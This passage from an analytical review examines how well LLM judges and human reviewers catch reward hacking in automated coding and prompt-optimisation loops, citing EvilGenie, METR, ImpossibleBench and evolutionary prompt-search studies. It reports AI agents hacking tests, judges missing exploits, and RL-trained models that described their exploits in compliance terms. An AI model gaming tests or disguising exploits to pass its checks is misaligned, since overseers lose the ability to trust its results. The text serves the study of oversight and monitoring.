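| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues call the judges highly effective on clear problems, but the percentages they report for the two agents imply only four hacks on those problems. A judge that missed one hack in three would still catch all four about one time in five. Their human reviewers read only 27 submissions, mostly ones that some check had flagged, and spot-checked the rest. The missed hacks in the table are therefore ones that another check caught. If every check missed a hack, the study probably counted the program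 as legitimate.

Judges made more errors in harder settings. Gabor and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for GPT-5, and they cite a rate of 4.6 per cent that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found on longer tasks. In both studies the judge missed 16.7 per cent of hacks. They also cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, where judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software than on contest problems.

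Both kinds of error do more harm in a loop because it produces many candidates. At METR's rate, a judge would reject about 45 honest programs in every 1,000. If it missed one hack in six and the misses were unrelated, a search that proposed ten different hacks would have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one past the judge.

In the study, the three agents hacked in a third of their submissions on the nine ambiguous problems, compared with about 1 per cent on the other 145. Some of the ambiguous problems are nearly impossible to pass without hacking, because the expected answer is an arbitrary choice among several valid ones. Repairing the tests for these problems would remove more hacks from this benchmark than any improvement in the judges. The results also complicate the claim that stronger models hack more. In a further comparison of ten models, the researchers found no significant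 trend over time, and the hacking rate fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable.

### People correcting the search

People can review a prompt loop by approving each change or by improving the procedure that produces the changes. Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*. They ran EvoPrompt's two algorithms on ten language tasks, with a Llama model of 8 billion weights as both generator and proposer. People read the proposer's output as it combined and altered prompts. If it overlooked differences between two prompts or added irrelevant text, they could clarify its instructions or improve its worked examples. They revised the instructions for differential evolution twice and those for the genetic algorithm once.

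| Version | Average change on test data | Tasks that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, first revision | +1.11 points | 9 of 10 |
| Differential evolution, second revision | +1.67 points | 10 of 10 |
| Genetic algorithm, one revision | +0.75 points | 8 of 10 |

The largest gain was 3.4 points, on classifying questions. Results on single tasks are noisy because evolutionary runs vary, but improvement on all ten would be unlikely if the second revision had no effect. The gains are still modest. Splitting the original differential-evolution request into four steps raised the average by 1.20 points, about as much as the first human revision.

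The corrections carried over to every later prompt, so a few interventions could affect a whole search. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can stop a harmful change, because nobody approved or rejected each candidate and the researchers were looking for poorly executed rewrites, not prompts that exploited the evaluator.

Grießhaber and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary review, in which people corrected any of the proposer's output that a judge marked as not following the instructions. This did not consistently improve performance, and they chose not to publish the results.

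A direct test would run the same loop with and without a person approving each change, then measure both results independently of the loop's evaluator. None of these studies or production reports made that comparison. At Slingshot AI, clinicians checked candidate prompts in every cycle, so there was no unreviewed version to compare. None of this work measures the benefit of having a person approve every change, the time it takes, or how many useful changes reviewers wrongly reject.

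### Checkers built from the same model

Many loops use one model as generator, proposer and judge, so the judge may overlook the faults that the model produces in its other roles. Suppose that two judges each miss one exploit in six. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 36, but if they always miss the same exploits, the second judge will catch nothing that the first missed.

A check can help even when the same model does the writing and the checking. In the experiments by Grießhaber and colleagues, the 8-billion-weight Llama model also judged the proposer's rewrites and requested another attempt, up to three times, when it found one unsatisfactory. This raised average scores by between 0.34 and 0.97 points, depending on the algorithm and on whether the rewriting took place in separate steps. The judge only had to decide whether the output followed the instruction, and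 it was more useful when it could check one step at a time. This is evidence that a model can catch some of its own careless mistakes, but not that it would recognise an exploit.

In Vesper's results, gpt-5.1-codex-mini flagged 92 programs per run by the stronger model in one setting and none of its own. This was probably because it had written no blatant exploits, rather than because it was blind to them, since none of its programs had an impossible score when it ran without an inspector. Subtler exploits could have escaped both the score filter and the inspector.

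In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged programs that Codex had written using GPT-5. It missed two hacks, both on one problem with an incorrect test. The judges saw the problem and the program but not the tests, so a program that had adapted to the bad test could look like an honest mistake. Many of the other judges missed hacks on the same problem, and both Anthropic models missed at least as many hacks on ambiguous problems as GPT-5 did. Showing the judge the tests might have solved this, but switching to another company's model wouldn't have.

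In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, hiding the revision history from the judge largely removed the inflated scores. This also suggests that the information a judge receives can matter more than which model it is. Neither study isolates the effect of a shared model. To do that, researchers would need to have several models produce exploits, have the same models check them, and have people label every program. They could then see whether each model missed more of its own exploits than of the others'. Gabor and colleagues tested seven judges, but their dozen hacks were far too few for this comparison.

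Even a checker that initially shares no blind spots with the proposer may lose its independence if the loop keeps learning from its rejections. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, models trained by reinforcement learning on realistic regulations kept adapting after the researchers closed each loophole, and learned to describe their exploits in compliance terms. Training changed those models' weights, so the result may not apply to prompt loops, but Wahi raises a similar concern about PROCTOR's proposer.
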